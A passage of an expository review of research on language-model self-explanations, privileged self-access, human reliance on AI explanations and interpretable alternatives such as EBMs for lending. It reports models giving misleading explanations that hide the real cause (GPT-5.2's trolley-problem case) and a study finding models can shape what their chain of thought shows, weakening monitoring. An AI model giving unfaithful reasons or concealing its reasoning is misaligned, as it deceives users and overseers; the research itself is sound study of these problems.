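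A correct self-explanation isn't enough to show that a model has this kind of access. Suppose a lender's language model refuses an application and gives the missing credit history as its reason. That may be true, but another model that read the application and the refusal might give the same reason from general knowledge of how lenders decide. A fair test checks whether the self-explanation is better than one from an outside explainer with the same evidence.

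Some apparent self-knowledge fails this test. A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks words, and models can sometimes report whether theirs is high or low. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes experiments by Song and colleagues in which these reports followed the style of the text the model had just written, not the actual setting. Another model could infer the temperature equally well from the same text.

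Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found a similar shortcut in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, where models had to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the raw input did as well as the models. When the researchers changed the labels to match nothing meaningful in the text, the models did little better than always choosing the most common label.

Singh and colleagues also describe an experiment with stronger controls, in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for each feature. The models could then report those weights accurately, though general knowledge wouldn't help anyone guess them. However, the models may have stored facts about themselves during training rather than observed their decisions as they made them.

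### Helping a reader predict the next answer

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested the self-explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None had been specially trained to explain itself. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Most questions required a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. In these pairs, the two people's records came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features.

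For each pair, five language models predicted the model's answer to the second question, once without the model's explanation of its first answer and once with it. The researchers used real records because invented edits can produce patients whose details make no medical sense.

They scored the explanations by *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

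If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 77%, the NSG is 0.07/0.30, or 0.23, which means the predictor makes 23% fewer mistakes. A rise from 90% to 97% is also seven points, but it gives an NSG of 0.70 because there were fewer mistakes to remove. An NSG of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative NSG means they made predictions worse.

All 18 models' explanations helped, with NSGs from 11.0% to 36.5%. The benefit depended heavily on the subject, with an average NSG across models of 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Larger models explained themselves better within the open Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

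Even an ideal explanation wouldn't reach an NSG of 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. The researchers estimated that a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would score 77.8%. The model's explanations scored 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% wasn't due to randomness.

### Explanations that fooled every predictor

Depending on the model, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The smallest models had the highest rates, but the rate was still 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

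One of GPT-5.2's misleading explanations concerned a version of the trolley problem in which a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, though anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again. It spared the women both times, which suggests that the pedestrians' sex influenced the choice. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

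The other datasets mostly don't support the idea that models generally use such explanations to hide prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two records differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

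### How much another model's explanation helps

Better predictions don't by themselves show privileged access, since any sensible explanation might have helped. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models, choosing an explainer that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for each family's three best models:

| Family being explained | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
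|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations helped a predictor more than another model's explanations did in every model family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But explanations from another model that happened to agree with the answer provided 88% to 95% of the benefit.

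The two explainers also didn't have quite the same evidence. Most of the models tested are reasoning models, and the outside explainer didn't see the target's chain of thought. The Gemma 3 models don't produce one, and they had the smallest advantage, though it was still statistically significant. The outside explainer also couldn't study how the target decided other cases. The gap was small enough that a better-informed outside explainer might have matched the model's own explanations.

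### Training models to explain their own computations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first posted November 2025) compared a model's explanations of itself with another model's, after training both on the same information about the target model. In one experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint to see whether its answer changed. A copy of Qwen and a Llama model of the same size then learned from examples to predict the results. A prediction counted as correct only if it correctly predicted whether the answer would change and, if so, what the new answer would be.

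After training, Qwen was right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored 8.9%. It rarely predicted that removing the hint would change the answer, although the hint had changed about half of the answers. So if Qwen had privileged access, prompting it for an explanation was not enough to reveal it.

Another experiment changed the target's activations instead of its input. For example, the researchers ran Qwen on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy. Qwen learned to predict such results with 64.0% accuracy, and Llama with 54.1%.

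Explainers also learned to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B. If a feature was active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". Another language model scored how well the descriptions matched reference ones, with a maximum of 100:

| Explainer | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B (the previous version) | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (a version trained to follow instructions) | 77.1 |
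| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (a much larger model) | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a better conversion of the activations | 74.1 |

The target's close relatives described its features as well as it did. The 70B model improved by ten points when the researchers gave it a better starting point for converting the smaller model's activations into its own format. So much of the advantage in this task seems to come from having similar activations, rather than from being the same model. The advantage is still useful to a developer, because with 0.8% of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached 35% of its own final score, which was lower.

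Both explainers read ordinary text in the experiment with hints, so a difference in format can't explain that result. Most likely, Qwen could work out what it would answer without the hint by, in effect, answering the question again. Llama had to learn which questions Qwen tends to get right. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models with the same information did. A model that simulates its own processing has privileged access, but it isn't necessarily observing how it reached its earlier answer.

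### A comparison that found no advantage

Karvonen and colleagues applied the same kind of test to the prompt edits from CHIVE. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether an edit would change an unexpected behaviour, such as Gemma's mistake about the range of `randomNum`. They trained each model once on data about itself and once on data about the other. All four training sets had 23,944 examples, and the settings were identical.

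Llama and Qwen each predicted the other model's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The evaluations used more than 1,300 new claims about each model.

This looks like a contradiction of Li and colleagues' result, especially as Karvonen and colleagues say they used the same pair of models. The tasks were very different, though:

| | Mayne and colleagues | Li and colleagues (hints) | Karvonen and colleagues |
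|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer's task | Give reasons for a decision | Predict an answer with the hint removed | Predict whether a prompt edit changes a behaviour |
| Target's output | Mostly a yes-or-no answer | One letter | Usually a long response |
| Training to explain | None | On results for the target | On results for the target |
| Outside explainer | A model that gave the same answer | A model with the same training | A model with the same training |
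| Advantage of self-explanation | 1.7 to 4.3 points | 25.3 points | None found |

Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues also found none in an experiment with hints, using GPT-4o and a larger Llama model. They also suggest that a more varied task may need more training data, because both models would have to learn how the target usually behaves before a model could benefit from any extra information about itself.

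The length of the output may matter too, although nobody has tested this directly. A model might work out a single-letter answer while it processes the question about the hint. It would be much harder to simulate how often an error would appear across many long responses to an edited prompt before giving a one-word prediction. If that is the reason, the results don't conflict, because models would have an advantage on questions they can quickly answer again and little or none on questions about long, open-ended responses. When a lender uses a language model to assess an applicant, the model's advantage in explaining a refusal would then depend on whether it gave a one-word decision or wrote a long assessment.

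Training a model to explain itself also changes the model. The training examples describe how it behaved beforehand, so it may be learning to explain a version of itself that no longer exists. *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a follow-up from Li's group, kept the training explanations fixed while the model's behaviour shifted, and found that the model's explanations matched its new behaviour better than the old behaviour it had been trained to describe. This is somewhat reassuring, and it is also a different kind of evidence for privileged access, since a model that had only memorised the examples would have kept describing its old behaviour.

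Karvonen and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by penalising Qwen3-8B during training for drifting from its original behaviour. The model's behaviour on ordinary prompts barely changed, but its predictions did not improve.

### Predicting behaviour and giving reasons

Training can be worthwhile even without privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on around 40,000 CHIVE claims each. Each model saw one of its own conversations and then answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether renaming `max` and `min` would change its description of the function.

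They then tested both models on hints, which the training had not targeted. Some prompts described a personal dispute from Reddit and added the user's opinion about who was in the wrong. Others were multiple-choice questions with a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model's answer always agreed with the hint, and the question was whether it would have given the same answer without the hint.

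Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always reported that the hint had mattered. After training, it reported this on the Reddit disputes in 82% of cases where the hint had mattered and 9% of cases where it hadn't. On the multiple-choice questions, the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still raised too many false alarms. The larger model almost never raised a false alarm, but even after training it reported the hint's influence in only 11% of the Reddit cases and 45% of the multiple-choice cases where the hint had mattered.

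Both models also improved on new CHIVE claims, including some from a separate set of conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The two models roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the conversation. So a user with access to a strong outside model could have asked that model instead.

Training the models to give reasons in their own words worked less well. The researchers used CHIVE's written explanations as examples, then asked the models questions such as "Why did you answer B?" On the hint tests, the larger model's accuracy at saying whether the hint was responsible rose from 59% to 68%, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. On the Reddit disputes, Qwen3-8B had almost never mentioned the user's opinion before training. Afterwards, it cited that opinion about as often when it hadn't mattered (82% of cases) as when it had (84%).

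Opus 4.8 did no better on the Reddit disputes, because it blamed the user's opinion every time. Language models have a reputation for agreeing with their users, and Opus may have relied on that reputation instead of the evidence in each case. Only the trained 397B model did better than chance, with figures of 61% and 31%. This is one of the few tests in which a model explained itself better than a strong outside model did.

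The researchers used other CHIVE conversations to test whether the explanations helped five language models predict the effects of prompt edits. The untrained models' explanations helped none of the five. After training, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, which could already predict well from the conversation alone. The trained models had learned to make confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

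Mayne and colleagues got much better results from models with no special training, probably because their questions were easier to explain. A patient's record has a few clearly labelled features, so an explanation can name the ones that mattered, while a long conversation could contain many possible causes. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their test may understate what the models learned, since a correct explanation may not mention the particular edit that a predictor has to judge.

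### What human readers gain

All of these predictors were language models, and people may not benefit as much. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. They rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5.

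With the explanations, the volunteers' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, an NSG of about 0.05. The study is too small to show that an improvement this small was real. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the question a second time.

Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the related question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a participant correctly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether students were guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail. In one, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that GPT-4 would consider police officers to be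 in danger, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

In Hong and Roth's tests, the explanations helped language models far more than they helped people. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for the stronger of two models and 31 points for the weaker one. When people and a language model answered the same questions, their predictions matched only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. An explanation with a high NSG among language models therefore may not help people as much.

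In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested how compressing models, a common way to make them cheaper to run, affects their self-explanations. Compression reduced the faithfulness of self-explanations by up to 3.9% on average. In a study with 48 people, it lowered ratings of trustworthiness and coherence by up to 8.5%. Ratings from a language model did not reliably agree with the human ratings.

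### When the reasoning isn't written down

A user who reads the model's chain of thought instead of an explanation written afterwards can still be given the wrong reasons, although Mayne and colleagues found that chains of thought also helped predictors. In one CHIVE test, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. The show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

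Chains of thought may also leave out more as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, and how far they can control what their written reasoning shows. Models that predicted text more accurately before further training could solve more without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what their written reasoning shows.

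The researchers describe both measures as imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. A self-explanation that only summarises the written reasoning would have the same gaps. If the lender's model settled on a refusal before it wrote anything, its chain of thought might discuss the applicant's income sensibly and never mention the actual reason for the refusal.

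## Is it better to improve the model or the explanation?

A lender whose applicants complain about its explanations has three options. It can make the scoring model more accurate, so that fewer people get a wrong decision. It can replace the model with an interpretable one, whose calculation is the explanation. Or it can keep the model and explain it better. It can do all three, but if its time and money are limited, it has to decide where to start.

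### What better explanations have to achieve

Suppose a loan officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with the help of model A, which is right in 70 cases. The officer wrongly overrules 5% of those, or 3.5 on average, which leaves 66.5. When the model is wrong, overruling it always gives the right answer, because there are only two possible answers. A more accurate model B is right in 80 cases, and an officer who always follows it gets 80 right. To do as well with model A, the officer must catch a share c of its 30 errors, where

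0.95 × 70 + 30c = 80

so c is 13.5/30, or 45%. The requirement rises quickly if the officer overrules more of the right answers:

| Right answers wrongly overruled | Errors the officer must catch to match model B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 30% | Impossible |

An explanation has to make people doubt the AI's wrong answers without making them doubt many of its right ones, and few experiments have found explanations that do this. In He and colleagues' loan study, the AI was right 70% of the time, but no group got more than 67% of its final decisions right.

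Overruling a very accurate model is even harder to justify. If a model is right in 97 of 100 cases, an officer who overrules 5% of its correct answers loses 4.85 of them. The officer would therefore do worse than the model even after catching all three of its errors.

The illustration assumes that model B is available, but a developer may have no way to gain ten points. It also treats all errors as equally serious. The officer doesn't have to follow model B every time, either. An officer who overruled 5% of its right answers and caught 45% of its 20 errors would get 85 cases right. However, the errors that remain in a better model may be harder to spot.

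### Accuracy, fidelity and trust

Accuracy also affects how much people trust a system. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied accuracy and explanations separately. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's help. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. (The researchers produced the worst one by training the best one on reversed labels.) Some participants saw four highlighted words that had driven the classifier's output, some saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlighting. This table shows the average trust, on a five-point scale, of the 286 people whose answers the researchers analysed:

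| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlighting | Random highlighting | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Trust depended mainly on accuracy, and no explanation raised it. Random highlighting lowered trust in the 76% classifier, while faithful highlighting did not.

People's behavior differed from what they reported. With the best classifier, people who saw faithful highlighting changed a correct label to match the classifier's mistake at 36% of opportunities, compared with 6% for people who saw no explanation. Each person had only about one such opportunity, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a faithful explanation can increase over-reliance while people report less trust.

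The three accuracy levels were so far apart that the experiment can't show what a realistic improvement, say from 76% to 80%, would do. Trust is also a poor measure of usefulness. Participants rated the 3% classifier much less predictable than the 97% one, although it was just as informative to anyone who realised they should do the opposite of what it suggested.

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) kept the model the same and changed only the explanations. In the experiment, 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Some saw a neural network's guess, and some of these also saw a heatmap of the parts of the photo that had supposedly mattered to that guess. The heatmap was produced from the same network, produced from another network trained on doctored photos whose backgrounds gave away the person's age, or was a random pattern away from the face.

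People who guessed without help were wrong by an average of 10.0 years. Seeing the network's guess reduced this to 8.4. The average error was 8.0 when the guess came with a faithful heatmap, 8.5 with one from the badly trained network and 8.7 with a random one, but none of these differed significantly from the error with no heatmap. The faulty heatmaps did not significantly reduce how closely people followed the network, although the results do not rule out a fairly large effect. Participants rated even the random heatmaps 4.7 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.4 for the faithful ones. One person noticed that the network seemed bad at recognising faces but felt that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

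Most of the benefit in this experiment came from the prediction. Both experiments are old and used simple highlighting, so they don't settle how people would react to a language model's prose.

### The argument for replacing the model

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that in areas such as criminal justice and medicine, developers should use interpretable models rather than try to explain opaque ones.

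Rudin argues that complex models often predict no better than simple ones when the data are structured and the features are meaningful, as with the entries in a loan application. This matters because a large advantage in predicting who will reoffend or repay a loan might justify using opaque models despite their worse explanations. Many different models fit a limited dataset about equally well, and if that collection of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. Freiesleben and colleagues' proposal for contesting decisions also relies on there being many good models, since it involves finding cases where they disagree.

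Rudin next argues that post hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation always matched the model, it would be a complete copy, and the developer could use the copy instead. If explanations match the model 90% of the time, users can't tell which 10% are wrong.

An explanation can also match the outputs but cite the wrong inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simpler model that used race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race directly.

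Even correct explanations may leave out too much. In one of Rudin's examples, heatmaps for an image classifier highlight almost the same parts of a photo as evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and for the label "flute".

Opaque models also make it harder for people to combine a model's output with what they know. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not realise this. It also needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

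Rudin concludes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid an opaque model whenever an interpretable one performs as well. A weaker rule would make companies report how accurate an interpretable model would have been. As an example, Rudin gives three machine-learned rules that predict that someone will be arrested within two years if they are

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
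- anyone with more than three previous offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had similar error rates to COMPAS.

The premise that explanations must be wrong applies best to explanations that try to imitate the whole model. A counterfactual describes only one altered application, and the lender can check it by running the model. Rudin replies that such statements are not enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because they don't help people combine the model's output with outside information. They can still be true, even if they are incomplete. The case for replacing opaque models therefore depends heavily on the claim that interpretable models are just as accurate. If they are, there is little reason to settle for partial explanations of an opaque one.

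Companies may still have a commercial reason to sell opaque models. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who thinks lawmakers could require interpretable models where they perform as well as opaque ones. The obstacle he sees is that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they could apply in their head. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, so some systems are opaque only because they are secret.

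### One curve for each input

Three rules are too crude for many tasks. Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine (EBM) is more flexible. It is a generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. The curve for income, for example, can rise steeply and then flatten out.

To learn these curves, an EBM cycles through the inputs many times. At each step it fits a very small decision tree to the errors that remain, using only one input. Adding up all the trees for that input gives its curve. The EBM can then add tables for pairs of inputs that matter in combination. The whole calculation is

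total = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

where b is a starting value, fᵢ is the curve for input i, and fᵢⱼ is the table for a pair of inputs. The second line turns the total into a score between 0 and 1.

An EBM that gave the refused applicant the same score of 0.30 might calculate it like this:

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.40 |
| Income | +0.20 |
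| No credit history | −1.00 |
| Income combined with no credit history | −0.20 |
| Loan size | −0.25 |
| Total | −0.85 |

A total of −0.85 gives a score of 0.30. If the applicant had two years of repayments on record, the credit history might contribute −0.15 and the combined term 0. The total would then be +0.20 and the score 0.55, enough for approval.

These numbers are the calculation itself, so the explanation must be faithful to it. They also show that a decent income contributed +0.20 but the missing history cancelled it, which SHAP's +0.05 for income didn't show.

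An exact explanation can still be hard to use. Few applicants would know what a contribution of −1.00 means, and a language model that put it into words could invent a reason for it. The curves also show what the model learned, not what causes people to default. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), additive models are highly interpretable only if they are simple enough, and even fairly simple ones become hard to read with more than two possible outcomes.

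EBMs are often large, too. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) reports that they averaged 2,278 table entries on 24 real datasets, more than the 1,674 end points in XGBoost's trees. Nobody could keep that many entries in mind. But only one entry from each curve or table applies to any one applicant, so a single decision is much easier to follow than the whole model.

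### How much accuracy it costs

In Krishnamoorthy's tests on 24 real datasets, the EBM performed almost as well as XGBoost and LightGBM, another model that adds up many decision trees. The EBM's average AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.908, level with XGBoost and just behind LightGBM's 0.909. Methods that kept the model to fewer than 150 components scored about 0.90.

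*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared how well ten models could identify people who had ever had a heart attack, using survey data from 442,067 Americans. The EBM's AUC was 0.843, and all ten models scored between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The choice of inputs made far more difference. Earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.89, but their models used two inputs that often follow from heart disease: a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and a chest scan. Removing both lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05.

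Broader comparisons are less favourable to Rudin. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark for predictions from tables, ranks models with Elo ratings, as in chess. On one leaderboard, the best version of the EBM scored 1,292, compared with 1,532 for LightGBM and 1,569 for a neural network called RealMLP. On the usual Elo scale, the 240-point gap means LightGBM would beat the EBM about 80% of the time. Elo ratings don't reflect the size of a win, so the benchmark also compares each model's error with that of the best model on each dataset. On average, the best model's error was 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. In *XNNTab* (2025), XGBoost beat the best interpretable model on six of seven datasets, though usually by a small margin.

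The opaque models have since improved. Tabular foundation models train once on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones, and then make predictions for a new dataset from labelled examples without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the makers of one such family, ranks their own models first on TabArena. A competitor, EXAONE-Tabular, has an Elo rating of 1,747, compared with 1,394 for the best version of CatBoost, a leading tree-based model. In *TabAbax* (2026), Cheng, Gao and colleagues trained another foundation model entirely on artificial data, and it ranks 11th of 99. Elo ratings from different leaderboards aren't directly comparable, but the EBM was already behind CatBoost in 2025, so it has probably fallen further behind the leaders.

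Rudin's claim is therefore true of some datasets and false of others. Lenders can't tell from a model's average lead on a benchmark how much they would gain on their own loans. In the heart study, the strongest foundation model, TabICL, beat the EBM by only 0.001 and took 1,154 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took 0.1 seconds. That study used older foundation models than those now at the top of TabArena, so newer models might change this result.

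### Where replacement doesn't work

Rudin's argument is strongest for data in tables. For images, Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains and that interpretability is much harder to define. Some networks compare parts of a photo with parts of training images and base their answer on the similarities. Users can see, for example, that a network classified a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those in particular training images. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from, but how they measure similarity is still opaque.

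Large language models have no interpretable substitute, because no rule list or set of curves can summarise a contract or answer a follow-up question. But this exception doesn't apply when a developer uses a language model for a task that doesn't need one. A lender with 24 numbers per applicant could calculate the score with an EBM and use the language model only for the conversation.

Interpretable models also take expertise and time to build, as Rudin concedes, and they don't guarantee better decisions. The bike-rental model in Kruschel and colleagues' experiment was interpretable, but people correctly answered only about a third of the questions about its faults.

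### Explanations that help people check

A developer who keeps an opaque model can try to make its mistakes easier to catch. One approach, *cognitive forcing*, makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to get people to consider the evidence for themselves, and cites a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues.

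Other experiments suggest that having people think first isn't always enough. One group in Chu and colleagues' study guessed each person's age before seeing the network's guess, and its average error was 8.5 years, compared with 8.4 for people who saw the network's guess straight away. Everyone in He and colleagues' loan study decided alone first, and those with explanations still gave up most of their correct decisions when the AI disagreed, even when a chatbot reminded them of their own reasons. People who think first have an answer to compare with the AI's, but they still have to work out which is right.

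*Evaluative AI*, which Tim Miller proposed in 2023, presents evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one. A loan officer might see that the applicant's income supports approval and that the missing credit history counts against it, without seeing a score. The officer would have no AI answer to over-rely on but would have more work to do, and the system could still present evidence selectively. The two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment, which had promising but uncertain results, are similar, although participants still saw the AI's answer.

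An explainer can also tell people why the AI is unsure. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, built a system called CLUE for language models that check a claim against several documents. It measures uncertainty by how evenly the model spreads its probability over three answers (the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither):

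u = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

CLUE then uses the model's internal activity to find pairs of phrases that seem to have influenced the answer, and another model labels each pair as agreeing or disagreeing. Finally, the fact-checking model explains its uncertainty using the three most important pairs.

To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted random words into the text. A faithful explanation should mention the words that changed the model's uncertainty the most. For explanations from an ordinary prompt, the correlation between how much a word changed the uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned it was slightly negative, between −0.13 and −0.03. With CLUE it was between 0.005 and 0.102, which is better but still very weak.

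Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, two from versions of CLUE and one from the ordinary prompt. A CLUE explanation came first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. Random ranking would have put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time, so these results are only about 6 points and 1 point above chance.

Warren and colleagues tested whether such explanations affect what people do. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims, with a language model's verdict on each and how certain it was. For example, one claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build, which the model judged false with 31% certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

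| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Sources of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The three groups did not differ significantly. People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, but some found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing.

All three groups could also open two source documents for each claim, and they reported using these most. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier study that linked to evidence on other websites, people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Putting the text on the same screen probably helped, and the task probably did too. In a trial run, people who had to decide whether a claim was true sometimes concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI.

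The participants were fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but we can't tell from the experiment how much the documents helped, because every participant had them. The researchers had also left out the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. Evidence can mislead in the same way as an explanation if the system picks it selectively.

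Even this level of scrutiny would not bring model A up to model B. Across all three groups, people accepted 73.4% of right verdicts and 35.7% of wrong ones. If they treated model A's answers the same way, and rejecting an answer meant choosing the opposite one, they would get about 71 of the 100 cases right, one more than model A alone and nine fewer than model B. This comparison is rough because people would probably reject fewer answers from a system that was right 70% of the time instead of half the time.

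### Faults that developers can repair

Explanations may be more useful to a model's developers than to its users. If an explanation helps a developer find a fault behind ten of model A's 30 errors, fixing that fault turns model A into model B. Every later user benefits, including those who never read an explanation.

The words "Posting" and "Host" in an explanation showed that Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on irrelevant details. Rudin mentions a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some images because of the type of scanner. Rudin generally opposes post hoc explanations but accepts that one would have exposed this problem. Anthropic's auditors used a similar clue to trace Claude's replies in Russian to faulty training examples.

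Interpretable models are easier to improve because developers can see every part. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where changing the algorithm on a fixed dataset changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data improved performance significantly, and the most accurate models the team found were simple.

Developers can also edit an EBM directly. In the heart study, the model detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but 75.4% of women's when the same threshold was used for everyone. Its tables showed that it used sex in combination with age, general health and smoking. Averaged over five runs, the gap between men and women was 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term involving sex reduced the gap to 4.3 points. Some of it remained because other inputs still reflected differences between men and women.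 A fuller repair, which also adjusted the starting value for each group, reduced the gap to 1.0 point.

However, Bin Tareaf and colleagues did equally well without looking inside the model. Setting separate thresholds for men and women reduced the gap to 1.3 points, and retraining with different weights for different groups reduced it to 0.9. Setting separate thresholds worked about as well on XGBoost. So the EBM helped the researchers see how the model used sex, but they didn't need it to close the gap. The repair also increased the difference in how reliable positive results were for men and women, from 3.8 to 7.0 points.

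Training a language model to explain itself better may also change how it behaves, so developers who do this should retest its accuracy.

### Which choice suits which situation

For predictions from tables, such as credit scores, it makes sense to try an interpretable model first. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving to additive ones if necessary, and measuring the gain at each step. A lender would struggle to justify giving up exact explanations for an opaque model that is only 0.001 better. But if the opaque model would prevent many wrong refusals, applicants may be better off with it and good counterfactual explanations.

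Accuracy should come first when users can't judge the answers, or when the system acts before anyone can check them. Explanations do little to help these users catch errors, and plausible ones may discourage them from trying. A developer who can't make the model more accurate could at least limit it to the kinds of cases it handles well.

Improving explanations is most promising when users can check an answer with less effort than it would take to work it out themselves. For example, a fact-checker can compare a verdict with two short documents on the same screen. In such cases, the explainer should direct users to the evidence instead of arguing for the answer.

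Developers working with large language models have two of the three options. They can improve the model by using explanations to find its faults, and they can give users evidence to check.

Improving a model's accuracy does not remove the need to explain its individual decisions. A lender that raised its model's accuracy from 70% to 80% would make fewer mistakes, but many of the applicants it refused would still be entitled to an explanation under European law. An applicant with no credit history would still need to know whether to build one, correct their credit file or contest the refusal.
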